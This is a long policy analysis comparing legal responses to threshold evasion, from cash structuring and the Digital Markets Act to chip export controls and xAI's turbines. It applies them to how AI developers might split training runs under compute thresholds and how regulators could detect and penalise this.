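Lawmakers dealt with split cash payments, interrupted jobs and swapped generators long before they wrote rules for AI. Some banned any arrangement whose purpose was to avoid a threshold. Others limited when a count could restart, or waited to see how companies stayed under a limit and then changed what the limit measured. These cases are only partly useful for AI, because money and machines are much easier to count than models.

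### Banning the purpose

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer could avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday, so Congress banned this in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it illegal to "structure" a transaction, or try to, to evade the report. Offenders face up to five years in prison, or up to ten if they were breaking another federal law at the same time or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

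Lawful and criminal deposits can look the same, so prosecutors have to prove why the customer divided the money. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much they have to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in October 1988 and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment that large but could accept a cashier's cheque without reporting it. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. He bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

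Ratzlaf admitted he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid it. He argued that this wasn't enough to convict him, because the law punished only "willful" violations and the government hadn't proved he knew structuring was itself a crime. The Court agreed by five votes to four.

The majority thought that dividing a payment wasn't obviously wrong. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might make small deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The Court also mentioned people who gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, which lawfully kept both gifts below the yearly reporting limit of the time. An 1862 law taxed cheques of $20 or more, and the Court had accepted in 1873 that someone could pay a $20 debt with two $10 cheques.

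Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that splitting tens of thousands of dollars specifically to keep a bank from reporting them was hardly innocent, because anyone who did so already knew that the government regulated large cash payments.

The dissent has the better argument about Ratzlaf himself, but the majority's example of a shopkeeper shows a problem with this kind of law. She earned her money honestly and might owe no extra tax, yet she has the same purpose as a drug dealer who makes the same deposits.

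The decision forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted began asking courts to overturn their convictions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived entry from its manual for prosecutors. Congress changed the law within nine months. For offences completed after 23 September 1994, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to evade the report, but not that they knew structuring was illegal.

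An AI law could run into the same difficulty if it required cloud providers to report large customers, because the customer, like Ratzlaf, would not be the one with the duty to report. There is less to argue about if the developer has to report its own training compute and the law adds the parts of a run together, because a developer that knows about the duty and hides half the run is failing to report.

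Ratzlaf's trip also shows that adding records together works within one bank but not across several. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each but, according to the dissent, cancelled when staff told them the bank would have to file a report. No bank could see what he had bought from the others. Similarly, if several cloud providers each hosted part of a training run, none would see the parts hosted by the others.

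### Who did the structuring ban catch?

Congress passed the ban to help catch people laundering drug money. But the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforced it mainly against people with legal incomes, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

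Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that among the 278 sampled investigations in which the auditors could tell where the money came from, 91% involved people or businesses that had obtained it legally. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that 231 cases, worth $17.3 million, involved neither an illegal source nor any tax violation that the auditors could identify.

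These people may still have been structuring. The audit reports where the money came from but not why its owners kept their deposits small, and some of them probably knew about the $10,000 threshold. But if they had nothing to hide, catching them did little to stop money laundering.

The IRS mostly used civil forfeiture, in which the government takes property without having to convict the owner. Congress had never required proof of willfulness for civil forfeiture in structuring cases, as the Supreme Court pointed out in *Ratzlaf*, so the 1994 amendment is not to blame either. The IRS changed its policy in 2014, and TIGTA describes the new rule as ending seizures of legally earned money in structuring cases unless the circumstances are exceptional. The auditors found that investigators continued to mishandle some cases afterward.

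An AI regulator could make the same mistake. A start-up whose engineers joke about the threshold in their emails would be an easy target, even if its model were harmless, while a large developer with careful lawyers might leave no written evidence. A ban based on purpose therefore needs some limit on enforcement, such as requiring that the combined activity would have triggered the duties. Even that wouldn't have protected most of the people in the audit, because a shopkeeper who deposits $19,000 in two parts has still deposited more than $10,000 in total.

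### Dividing services under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms connect businesses with customers. A company qualifies partly by passing thresholds for financial size and number of users. Article 13, as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 13 Anti-circumvention*, forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around those thresholds, whether through contracts, technology or any other means. The drafters presumably made the list so broad because a narrower one could let a new problem appear as soon as regulators dealt with the last, a pattern Franck and Peitz (2023) compare to a game in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*.

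Article 13 also depends on purpose, because a company breaks it only if it divides the service "in order to" avoid the thresholds. The consequence is quite different from the American one, though. The European Commission can still designate the company as a gatekeeper, which would give it the duties it tried to avoid, but nobody would go to prison for the division.

This seems a much better model for AI than the structuring offence. If a regulator wrongly decides that two training projects are really one, the developer has to write some unnecessary reports, which is less serious than losing your savings. A regulator can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a criminal court would need.

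The Commission can also demand information from a company as soon as it suspects that the company is dividing its services this way. It needs this power because the best evidence of purpose is usually inside the company. The power works partly because the Commission already knows the companies concerned, which are few and very large. But a regulator may never have heard of an AI developer that has always stayed below a compute threshold.

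Article 13 doesn't settle what counts as one service. Two apps with separate teams and customers may be two services, even if their owner is glad that neither reaches the threshold. The question is harder for AI models, because a developer can give two models different names and customers even though the models share most of their weights.

### When does a gap break the chain?

A ban on splitting or restarting records to avoid a threshold requires evidence of intent, which can be hard to find. A law can avoid some of that difficulty by specifying when a new record counts as a continuation of an old one, but people may then game the specification.

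EU employment law limits the use of successive temporary contracts to fill what is really a permanent job, but it left each country to define "successive". Greece counted contracts as successive only if they were no more than 20 working days apart, so an employer could avoid the limits by waiting slightly longer between contracts.

Konstantinos Adeneler and 17 colleagues had worked for ELOG, the Greek Milk Organisation, on a series of eight-month contracts. The gaps between these ranged from 22 days to almost 11 months, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court of Justice interprets the framework agreement on fixed-term work* (2006). They asked a Greek court to treat their jobs as permanent. (If the 22 days were calendar days, the shortest gap had only about 16 working days in it, so the Greek definition wouldn't have broken the chain every time.)

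Under the Greek rule, an employer could repeatedly hire someone for eight months and then send them home for a month. The employee would work about 89% of the time without the contracts ever counting as successive. A chatbot timer that resets after a short break works the same way.

The European Court of Justice held in *Adeneler v Ellinikos Organismos Galaktos (ELOG)* (2006) that EU law didn't allow the 20-day definition. In its press release, the Court called the definition "inflexible and restrictive". The definition would have left many workers without protection and allowed employers to misuse temporary contracts.

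The Court didn't replace 20 days with another number. An employer that renews temporary contracts needs a reason based on the particular work and its conditions, and can't rely only on a general law that permits them. The Court also looked at whether the contracts really covered "fixed and permanent needs". If they did, and Greek law offered no other effective remedy against the misuse in that sector, Greece couldn't absolutely forbid turning them into permanent ones.

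Agence Europe's *Court clarifies concept of successive fixed-term employment relationships* reports that, in a later case from Madrid, the Court found that successive employment covered health workers who had been in continuous service for years under fixed-term contracts. Neither a month's gap nor the paperwork for an appointment necessarily determines whether employment is successive.

The question about permanent needs is the useful part of *Adeneler* for AI. If a companion app kept restarting chats just before the three-hour reminder, a regulator could ask whether the user was really having one long conversation, without having to prove that anyone designed the app to avoid the reminder.

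But the Greek workers had advantages that an AI regulator may not have. They knew exactly when they had worked, had a strong reason to sue, and could rely on an EU directive that limited what Greek law could do. A court applying a state AI law that simply specifies "three hours" has no higher rule it can use to override a badly chosen number. Flexible tests also take time to apply. ELOG's workers had to go to court to find out the legal status of their contracts, and an app can't wait for a court ruling each time a user returns from a break.

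### Counting the replacement engine

American air pollution law uses a more mechanical rule. The law distinguishes stationary engines, such as power plant generators, from "nonroad" engines, which include many portable ones. The distinction matters because a stationary source may need an air permit before anyone builds or operates it.

An owner could try to keep a permanent generator in the nonroad category by putting it on wheels. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Highway, Stationary, and Nonroad Programs* (2008) therefore excludes a portable engine from that category if it stays at one location for more than 12 consecutive months. Swapping the generator for another after 11 months does not restart the clock, because the regulation counts both engines' time if the replacement is at the same location and is meant to do the same or similar work.

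Here is how the 12-month test applies to a few portable generators, leaving aside the special provisions for seasonal sites:

| Arrangement at one site | What counts towards the limit | Can it still be a nonroad engine? |
|---|---|---|
| One generator for 11 months | 11 months | Yes |
| One generator for 7 months, then a replacement for 7 | 14 months | No |
| One generator in its second month, which the owner plans to keep for three years | The planned three years | No |
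| Two generators side by side for 11 months | 11 months each | Yes |

The third row is included because the regulation covers an engine that "remains or will remain" for more than 12 months. An owner who plans to keep an engine in place for three years can't treat the first year as exempt. Like the American AI laws that count the compute a developer intends to use, the regulation can require proving a plan that nobody wrote down.

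As the last row shows, the replacement clause prevents an owner from restarting the clock but doesn't combine machines that run at the same time. Addressing a site's total pollution requires a separate rule.

The word "function" would be harder to apply to AI models than to generators. A generator produces electricity, so it's usually easy to see when another has replaced it. A general-purpose model can write code, translate and answer medical questions, and so can its successor. If a law added up the training compute of every model with a similar function, a developer's total would rise with each new product until even a small model exceeded the threshold. The clause would work better for rules about time, where one chatbot session does take over from another.

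### xAI's turbines

The same category became important to AI when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began powering its data centres around Memphis with gas turbines. It used up to 35 turbines at Colossus 1, the first of these data centres. TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* reports that xAI relied on a local rule allowing generators to run for up to 364 days without a permit. xAI eventually removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

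The larger dispute concerns Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, where trailer-mounted turbines power the Colossus 2 data centre. In 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that it didn't need air permits because the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary", and allowed them to run for up to 12 months. In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI for operating a power plant without the permits that it says the federal Clean Air Act requires.

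xAI's position is that mobile turbines don't need a permit. It also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that private lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. Judge Debra Brown rejected all three arguments on 30 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She found that the turbines aren't "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, even though they stand on trailers.

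The court ruled only on whether the lawsuit could continue, not on whether xAI had broken the law. Still, the ruling shows why relabelling may fail as a defence even when one regulator has accepted the label. xAI could point to a statement from the state agency that it needed no permit. Relying openly on a regulator's advice is very different from hiding turbines, so it is difficult to call the company's conduct plain evasion.

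The ruling wasn't about the federal replacement clause, and nothing in the court case so far suggests that xAI swapped turbines to restart the 12-month clock. However, Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the state recently let some turbines run for an extra five months because the permanent ones were late. A turbine that uses the whole extension would run for 17 months. On a plain reading of the federal definition, a turbine that stays at one site that long can't be a nonroad engine, whether or not it has wheels.

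It's disputed whether gas turbines belong in that category. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new emission standards for turbines. A letter on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's website quotes the agency as explaining that it had historically regulated even portable turbines "as stationary sources". The NAACP treats this as confirmation that xAI needed permits, and TechSpot says the EPA closed a loophole.

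That may be too strong. Clark Hill, a law firm, notes that the same document suggests the EPA could regulate turbines as nonroad engines in future, and that the new standards contain a conditional exclusion for temporary turbines. The EPA's plans might therefore help xAI, even though its account of the past helps the NAACP.

The company has agreed with the state to remove the temporary turbines. It put their number at 69 in a statement of 30 July, reproduced in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026) reports that removal will take until July 2027 and that a permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant will replace the turbines. (SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.) The company says that local air quality still meets or exceeds federal standards. In November, Mississippi's permit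 board upheld the permit for 41 permanent turbines, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

The data centre will therefore have needed continuous power from 2025 onwards, first from machines the state called temporary and then from permanent ones. In the language of *Adeneler*, this looks like a fixed and permanent need. There was still a practical reason to use temporary machines, because the permanent plant wasn't ready. An AI developer might similarly defend a "preview" model that serves millions of people while the final version is in testing. This argument is reasonable for a short period, but gets weaker with each extension.

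### Changing the measure

A regulator can also wait to see how companies respond to a threshold and then measure something else. The US government did this with its export controls on AI chips.

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that passed two limits at once. One limit was on processing speed. The other, 600 gigabytes per second, was on how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. This was lawful, and Nvidia did it openly.

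The department's October 2023 rule dropped the limit on data exchange. It relied instead on *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. For the A100 this gives

312 × 16 = 4,992

The new threshold was 4,800. Since the A800 had the same score as the A100, slowing down its connections no longer helped.

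This left an obvious opening for splitting, because a customer could buy twice as many chips of half the size. The department therefore added *performance density*, which divides total processing performance by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The A100 measures about 826 square millimetres, so its density is

4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04

A chip with a total processing performance of only 1,600 was now restricted if its density was at least 5.92. If Nvidia had cut the A100's design in half, each half would have had a performance of 2,496 and an area of 413 square millimetres. The rule would still have applied, because halving both numbers leaves their ratio, the density, at 6.04.

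Even this doesn't work if the chips are small enough. Four quarter-sized chips would each have a performance of 1,248, below the minimum of 1,600, and would escape. But connecting many small chips costs money and slows them down, so at some point splitting stops being worthwhile. A designer could also lower the density by spreading the same performance over a larger chip, but the extra silicon makes each chip more expensive.

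Changing the measure worked against the A800, but Nvidia responded by designing another chip, the H20, around the new limits. Its total processing performance was about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which another part of the 2023 rule began, and its density was also low enough. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China too.

The delay matters more for chips than it would for models. Nvidia had about a year to sell the A800 legally, and a later rule can't bring back a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre. But if lawmakers change how they count training compute, they can apply the new count to models that developers still offer to the public. They might choose not to, because it would be unfair to a company that had followed the old rule.

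Performance density has no obvious equivalent for training. It worked for chips because area is easy to measure and because small chips together can do much of what a large one does, which isn't usually true of small training runs. The more useful lesson is that the department considered what customers could do with the chips together, after assessing each chip separately in its first rule.

### What companies do near a threshold

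Court cases and chip designs show what particular people tried, but not how often companies respond to thresholds. Economists have measured this in other fields by comparing behaviour before and after a law changed.

Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) is about mergers in the United States. Companies must notify the government before a large merger, so officials can investigate whether it would harm competition. In February 2001, the basic threshold for notification rose from $15 million to $50 million. Mergers between those two sizes were still subject to the same competition law, but companies generally no longer had to report them in advance.

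Notifications fell from about 4,900 in the 2000 fiscal year to about 1,200 in 2002. The drop alone is weak evidence of the exemption's effect, because a merger boom ended at the same time. Wollmann therefore compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones, which still required notification. He also separated mergers within an industry, where competition is most at risk, from other mergers. Any economy-wide change in mergers between competitors should have affected the larger deals too.

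Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann argues that the duty to notify had discouraged these mergers, and that companies went ahead once they expected less scrutiny. This is fairly convincing, because it's hard to think of another reason why such mergers would rise specifically in the newly exempt range.

The study shows that a reporting threshold can change what companies do, even if the rules on their conduct stay the same. That matters for a proposal to raise or lower an AI threshold, because a developer that no longer has to publish its safety tests may also do fewer of them. The study doesn't show companies splitting deals to stay under $50 million. Industry categories are also a rough guide to who competes with whom, and a rise in mergers doesn't prove that customers paid more.

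Kazuki Onji's *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (2009) studies a case closer to splitting. When Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in 1989, it let companies with sales of up to 500 million yen use a simplified scheme. A company normally paid tax on its sales minus its purchases. Under the simplified scheme, most small businesses could assume their purchases were 80% of their sales, whatever they actually spent.

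A company with sales of 1.2 billion yen and purchases of 720 million would normally pay 3% of the difference, or 14.4 million yen. If its owner split it into three companies with sales of 400 million each, all three could use the simplified scheme. Each would pay 3% of 80 million, for a total of 7.2 million yen, which is half the original bill even though the combined business would be the same size.

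Onji compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax began and found more of them clustered just below 500 million yen afterwards. This is consistent with larger firms presenting themselves as several small ones. The comparison with earlier years matters because firms might have clustered there for an unrelated reason.

A cluster can have other causes, though. Some owners may have turned away business to stay small, and others may have under-reported their sales. Only splitting would leave the real activity unchanged. You can't tell these causes apart just by counting companies of each size, because you would also need to know which companies had the same owners.

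The revenue tests in the American AI laws are the nearest equivalent, and their affiliate clauses should prevent the simplest form of splitting. A study like Onji's would not work for compute thresholds, because it needs thousands of companies and only a small number can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

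## How could a regulator find split records, and what could it do about them?

A developer that splits a large training run still has to do all the computing somewhere. If it rents the chips, a cloud company records each job and sends a bill. If it owns them, its own engineers know what the jobs were for. Most methods for finding split records are meant to bring this evidence together so that somebody can add up the computing.

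### Adding up jobs across cloud providers

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud providers begin the search for split records. Each provider would confirm who its customers are, then sort their jobs by three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and how fast the machines exchange data. The provider would classify a job as training if it is high on all three measurements or if the customer declares it as training, and as potential training if it is high on only one or two. The provider wouldn't have to read the customer's code or data.

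The second step is to consider all of one customer's flagged jobs together, over any period, and add up those that ran one after another and those that ran side by side while exchanging a lot of data. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model within about three years, somebody inspects the customer.

For this to work, providers have to flag jobs far smaller than the ones the law covers. Seferis and Fist suggest a screening level of 10²⁴ operations for a legal threshold of 10²⁶, since

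100 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁶

If providers flagged only jobs above 10²⁶ operations, they would flag none of the jobs in a run split into 100 jobs of 10²⁴. To detect that run, they would have to screen for jobs of 10²⁴, a hundredth of the threshold. The same ratio applied to the European threshold of 10²⁵ gives a screening level of 10²³. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos used, about $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, a job of 10²⁴ costs around $1 million. Screening at 10²⁴ would not flag hobbyists, but it would flag many companies that have no plans for a frontier model.

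The records have to come from every provider, because no provider can see the parts of a run that others hosted. Even with all the records, this method can raise false alarms, because it adds up jobs for each customer, while the AI laws count compute for each model. A company that trained eleven unrelated models over several years, at 10²⁵ operations each, would pass 10²⁶ in total without doing anything wrong. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect few providers and customers to operate at this scale. That seems reasonable if an alarm only leads to questions, but an alarm would be a poor basis for a penalty.

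The proposal relies on five assumptions:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training;
- they can measure jobs without invading their customers' privacy;
- they can check customers' identities;
- they can report large jobs to each other or to a central body;
- developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The fourth is the hardest to satisfy, because it needs cooperation between competing companies and probably between the United States, the EU and China. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this reporting exists only in part. The third is also harder than it sounds, because a provider may know who each customer is without knowing that two of them have the same owner.

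Seferis and Fist support all this by reasoning through different cases. They haven't tested the method on real frontier training, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent it. Their main legal example is the now-rescinded Executive Order 14110. They expect the levels to need regular revision because, according to estimates they cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold every year. Detection would become less reliable if developers could train frontier models efficiently across many separate sites.

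### Checking the training that a provider declares

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reviewed the EU's options in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study doesn't recommend a particular combination of options or represent the Commission's position. Heim, one of its authors, had earlier written a proposal with Fist to use cloud providers as intermediaries. Both the study and Seferis and Fist's paper build on that proposal, so their agreement about cloud records isn't independent.

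A provider might declare a model but understate its compute. The easiest check is to estimate the compute both from the chips and hours used and from the model's size and training data. A regulator could also estimate it from the electricity used. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the method is much better at finding a huge understatement than a small one. A provider trying to stay just under a threshold needs only a small understatement. If it used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and reported 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure would be only 1.7 times the reported one.

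The comparison also can't detect a developer that invents a consistent set of figures. For that, the regulator needs a source outside the company, such as the cloud provider's records of how many chips the developer used, for how long, and how they were connected. These records give an upper limit on the compute used for training, because the developer may have used some of it for other work. They are less useful if the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company.

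Access to the records may be a bigger obstacle than measurement. According to Erben and colleagues, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or would have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest a voluntary version in which AI developers ask their cloud providers for records and submit them as proof. This would let honest developers near a threshold show that they were below it, but dishonest developers would presumably not ask for the records.

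A regulator could also use a model's test scores to estimate how much compute its training probably needed. This requires no access to the company, but distillation and reasoning training have made the link between scores and compute much weaker. A small model with surprisingly high scores might have had a hidden training run, or it might have been distilled from a stronger model.

Even a correct total might not be enough to verify an agreement between rival countries, where a state could gain a strategic advantage by cheating secretly. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* considers such agreements, and its author doubts that checking only aggregate figures, such as a model's total training compute, would be enough. A domestic regulator that can interview employees and inspect documents has an easier job.

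### Searching for training that nobody declared

If a provider hasn't declared a model, the regulator has no figure to check and must start by finding out who could have trained it. One option is to make cloud companies identify every customer with access to more than a certain amount of compute. Erben and colleagues note that this information could include a customer's corporate structure and ultimate owners, which would help the regulator link affiliates that Seferis and Fist's method might treat as separate customers.

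The United States has adopted a version of this for a different purpose. A Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a cluster that size would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations.

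The rule applies according to a customer's ultimate parent company rather than its name, and it covers intermediaries that knowingly serve Chinese firms. A data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers counts as potentially in violation, which gives it less reason to stay silent. The General Court treated Zalando in much the same way, counting all its visitors when the company couldn't separate them. But ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which also doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States.

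Regulators could also map the largest computing clusters and their owners. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Chip sellers could report large sales. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 40% of that peak would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but consider these intrusive methods most appropriate as a last resort against high-risk actors suspected of persistent fraud.

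A map shows who could have trained a large model but not who did, because a big cluster may spend most of its time answering users' questions or running many small experiments. Chips that securely record their own work would give much better evidence, but in 2025 the study found that the technology for a complete system wasn't available. Such a system would also need chipmakers, cloud companies, developers and governments around the world to cooperate.

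### Auditing how a company uses its compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project (17 November 2026), proposes that companies account for all their computation, including small runs. Dean and Larsen designed the proposal to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the records it creates could also help reveal split training runs.

Each company would log every job with its owner, chips, time and data. The log for a research job would also list any jobs it started, which would make it harder to present the stages of one project as unrelated. The company would convert all the work into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and classify it by purpose. An independent auditor would check a public summary, perhaps every two weeks. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, 64% of a company's compute goes to research that makes models more capable and 19%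 to serving customers.

The company could try to put capability research in another category. To discourage this, each summary would describe about 30 projects from the category of research that doesn't improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that category's compute was in the wrong place, the chance that at least one misclassified project would appear in the sample is about

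1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 2% was in the wrong place, the chance falls to about 45%. Either way, someone still has to recognise the project from its description. Dean and Larsen admit that the line between capability research and other work is hard to define.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two tasks for an auditor. The first is to confirm that the compute the auditor can see went where the company claims, and the second is to make sure the company has no other compute. The second matters more for splitting, because a perfect log of one data centre is little help if half the training happened in another.

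Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That figure is a forecast based on their analysis of how companies might cheat, not on a trial. In the blog version of the proposal, they say they published it relatively quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

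An error of 6% would be small for checking how a company divides its compute, but large for enforcing a threshold. At the rate assumed above, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. An error of 6% of that total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations, over seven times the American threshold. The individual entries in the log could therefore be more useful to a regulator than the audited percentages, because the entries might show which jobs contributed to the same model.

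Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first include these summaries in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, then move them to documents that carry greater legal liability, such as their financial disclosures. This should make chief executives more careful about what they sign, but it wouldn't stop them from lying or stop staff from hiding things from them.

### What employees and invoices could show

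Job records rarely show why a company divided its work. An employee who attended the planning meeting might know, so whistleblowers are particularly important for any rule that depends on purpose. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest that protection should cover staff at cloud companies as well as AI developers, since staff at either might notice a false report.

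SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs, or an accountant who pays for them, might not qualify, although either could be the first to notice that two projects are really one. California's general whistleblower law may still protect them if they report a violation to the government.

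Financial records are useful because companies keep them anyway, and investors and tax authorities also rely on them. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million. Suppose a provider declares 8 × 10²⁴ operations for its only large model, which would cost $5.6 million at that price, but its training bills come to $20 million. The regulator would have good reason to ask about the difference.

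The answer might be innocent. The provider may have paid for failed experiments that the Commission lets it leave out, or it may have paid a high price. Prices also change, and the same study estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation as it did the year before. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) adds that a counting method should limit gaming without discouraging responsible risk management. A regulator that treated all spending on computing as training would be more suspicious of developers that spent heavily on safety tests.

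### Looking for a cluster below the line

A regulator could also look for a cluster of records just below a threshold, as Onji did with Japanese companies. If the threshold had no effect, a record close to it should be about equally likely to fall on either side. The table shows how many records would have to fall below the threshold for the probability of that happening by chance to be under 5%.

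| Records close to the threshold | Number that must be below it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 53% |

Even a slight excess below the threshold is noticeable among 1,000 companies, but with only ten AI models, nine would have to be below it to stand out. By the count Crowell & Moring reported, only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ operations, and even fewer must be close to it.

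A 30% margin of error in compute estimates also makes it unreliable to compare the number of models just below a threshold with the number just above it. And because smaller models are more common than larger ones, a regulator should expect somewhat more models just below any threshold, even if no developer knows about it.

American regulators would have trouble getting the data, since the state laws don't expressly require developers to report their totals. The test would work better for user accounts or company revenues, where the numbers are larger. Even then, a regulator couldn't tell from a cluster alone what caused it, but could use it to decide where to start looking.

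### What the Commission can do

The Commission can ask about compute before a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, so it can question a provider that claims to be just below 10²⁵. The AI Act generally requires providers of general-purpose models to document their compute use, training time and energy consumption, and to provide this information on request, though some open-source models are exempt. This power applies to the model's provider, so it doesn't give the Commission the same access to an independent cloud company's records.

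If a provider should have notified the Commission about a model but didn't, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns the model exists. It can also designate models below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This power could be very useful against splitting, because the Commission wouldn't have to prove that three training projects were really one if the resulting model was capable enough to designate anyway.

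The Commission can also evaluate the model itself and order the provider to reduce the model's risks, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The higher limits of 7% and €35 million that Yew and colleagues cite are for banned uses of AI.

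These fines cover breaches of the provider's duties and incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. A company that hid half a training run could be fined both for failing to notify and for lying about it afterwards. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but not that it meant to avoid the threshold.

### What California and Illinois can do

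SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The penalties apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report a safety incident, break their own safety framework or make certain false statements. The penalty section doesn't cover frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, though they must still publish a transparency report.

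A $1 million fine is about 1% of the estimated $100 million cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations. A developer with a 10% chance of getting caught once would face an average penalty of $100,000. Several missing reports could count as several violations, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but the fine by itself seems too small to deter a company with billions in revenue.

The rule on false statements is narrow. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also can't mislead people about whether it follows its safety framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

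A false compute total doesn't clearly fit either category. If a company claimed that its model had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations when the true total was 1.2 × 10²⁶, it could argue that the claim was about arithmetic, not catastrophic risk. It would still have had to publish a transparency report, because the law applies according to the true total. If the company had promised in its framework to publish accurate compute records, as Dean and Larsen recommend, the attorney general would have a much easier argument.

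Illinois's independent audits begin in 2028 at the earliest. An auditor who can compare a developer's training logs with its bills might notice that two models came from the same run. But only large frontier developers must be audited, so a developer that stays out of that category by splitting its records never has to hire an auditor. The audits are more likely to reveal a second, hidden model at a company that Illinois already regulates.

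### Is splitting itself illegal?

Neither the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models nor the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois expressly ban splitting a training run to avoid a compute threshold. They have no equivalent to the offence of structuring cash deposits or to the Digital Markets Act's ban on dividing services. The AI Act's fines for deliberately misclassifying high-risk systems don't cover training compute.

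These laws instead rely on adding records together, so the offence is failing to file a notice or report. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent, but this approach doesn't cover cases where the law doesn't add the records together, such as the EU's chain of three independent modifiers. In those cases, even a memo admitting that the arrangement was meant to avoid the threshold might not make it illegal.

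As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly brought a case under any of these laws for splitting training runs. This is weak evidence that nobody has split them, because the Commission could not fine these providers until August and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet.

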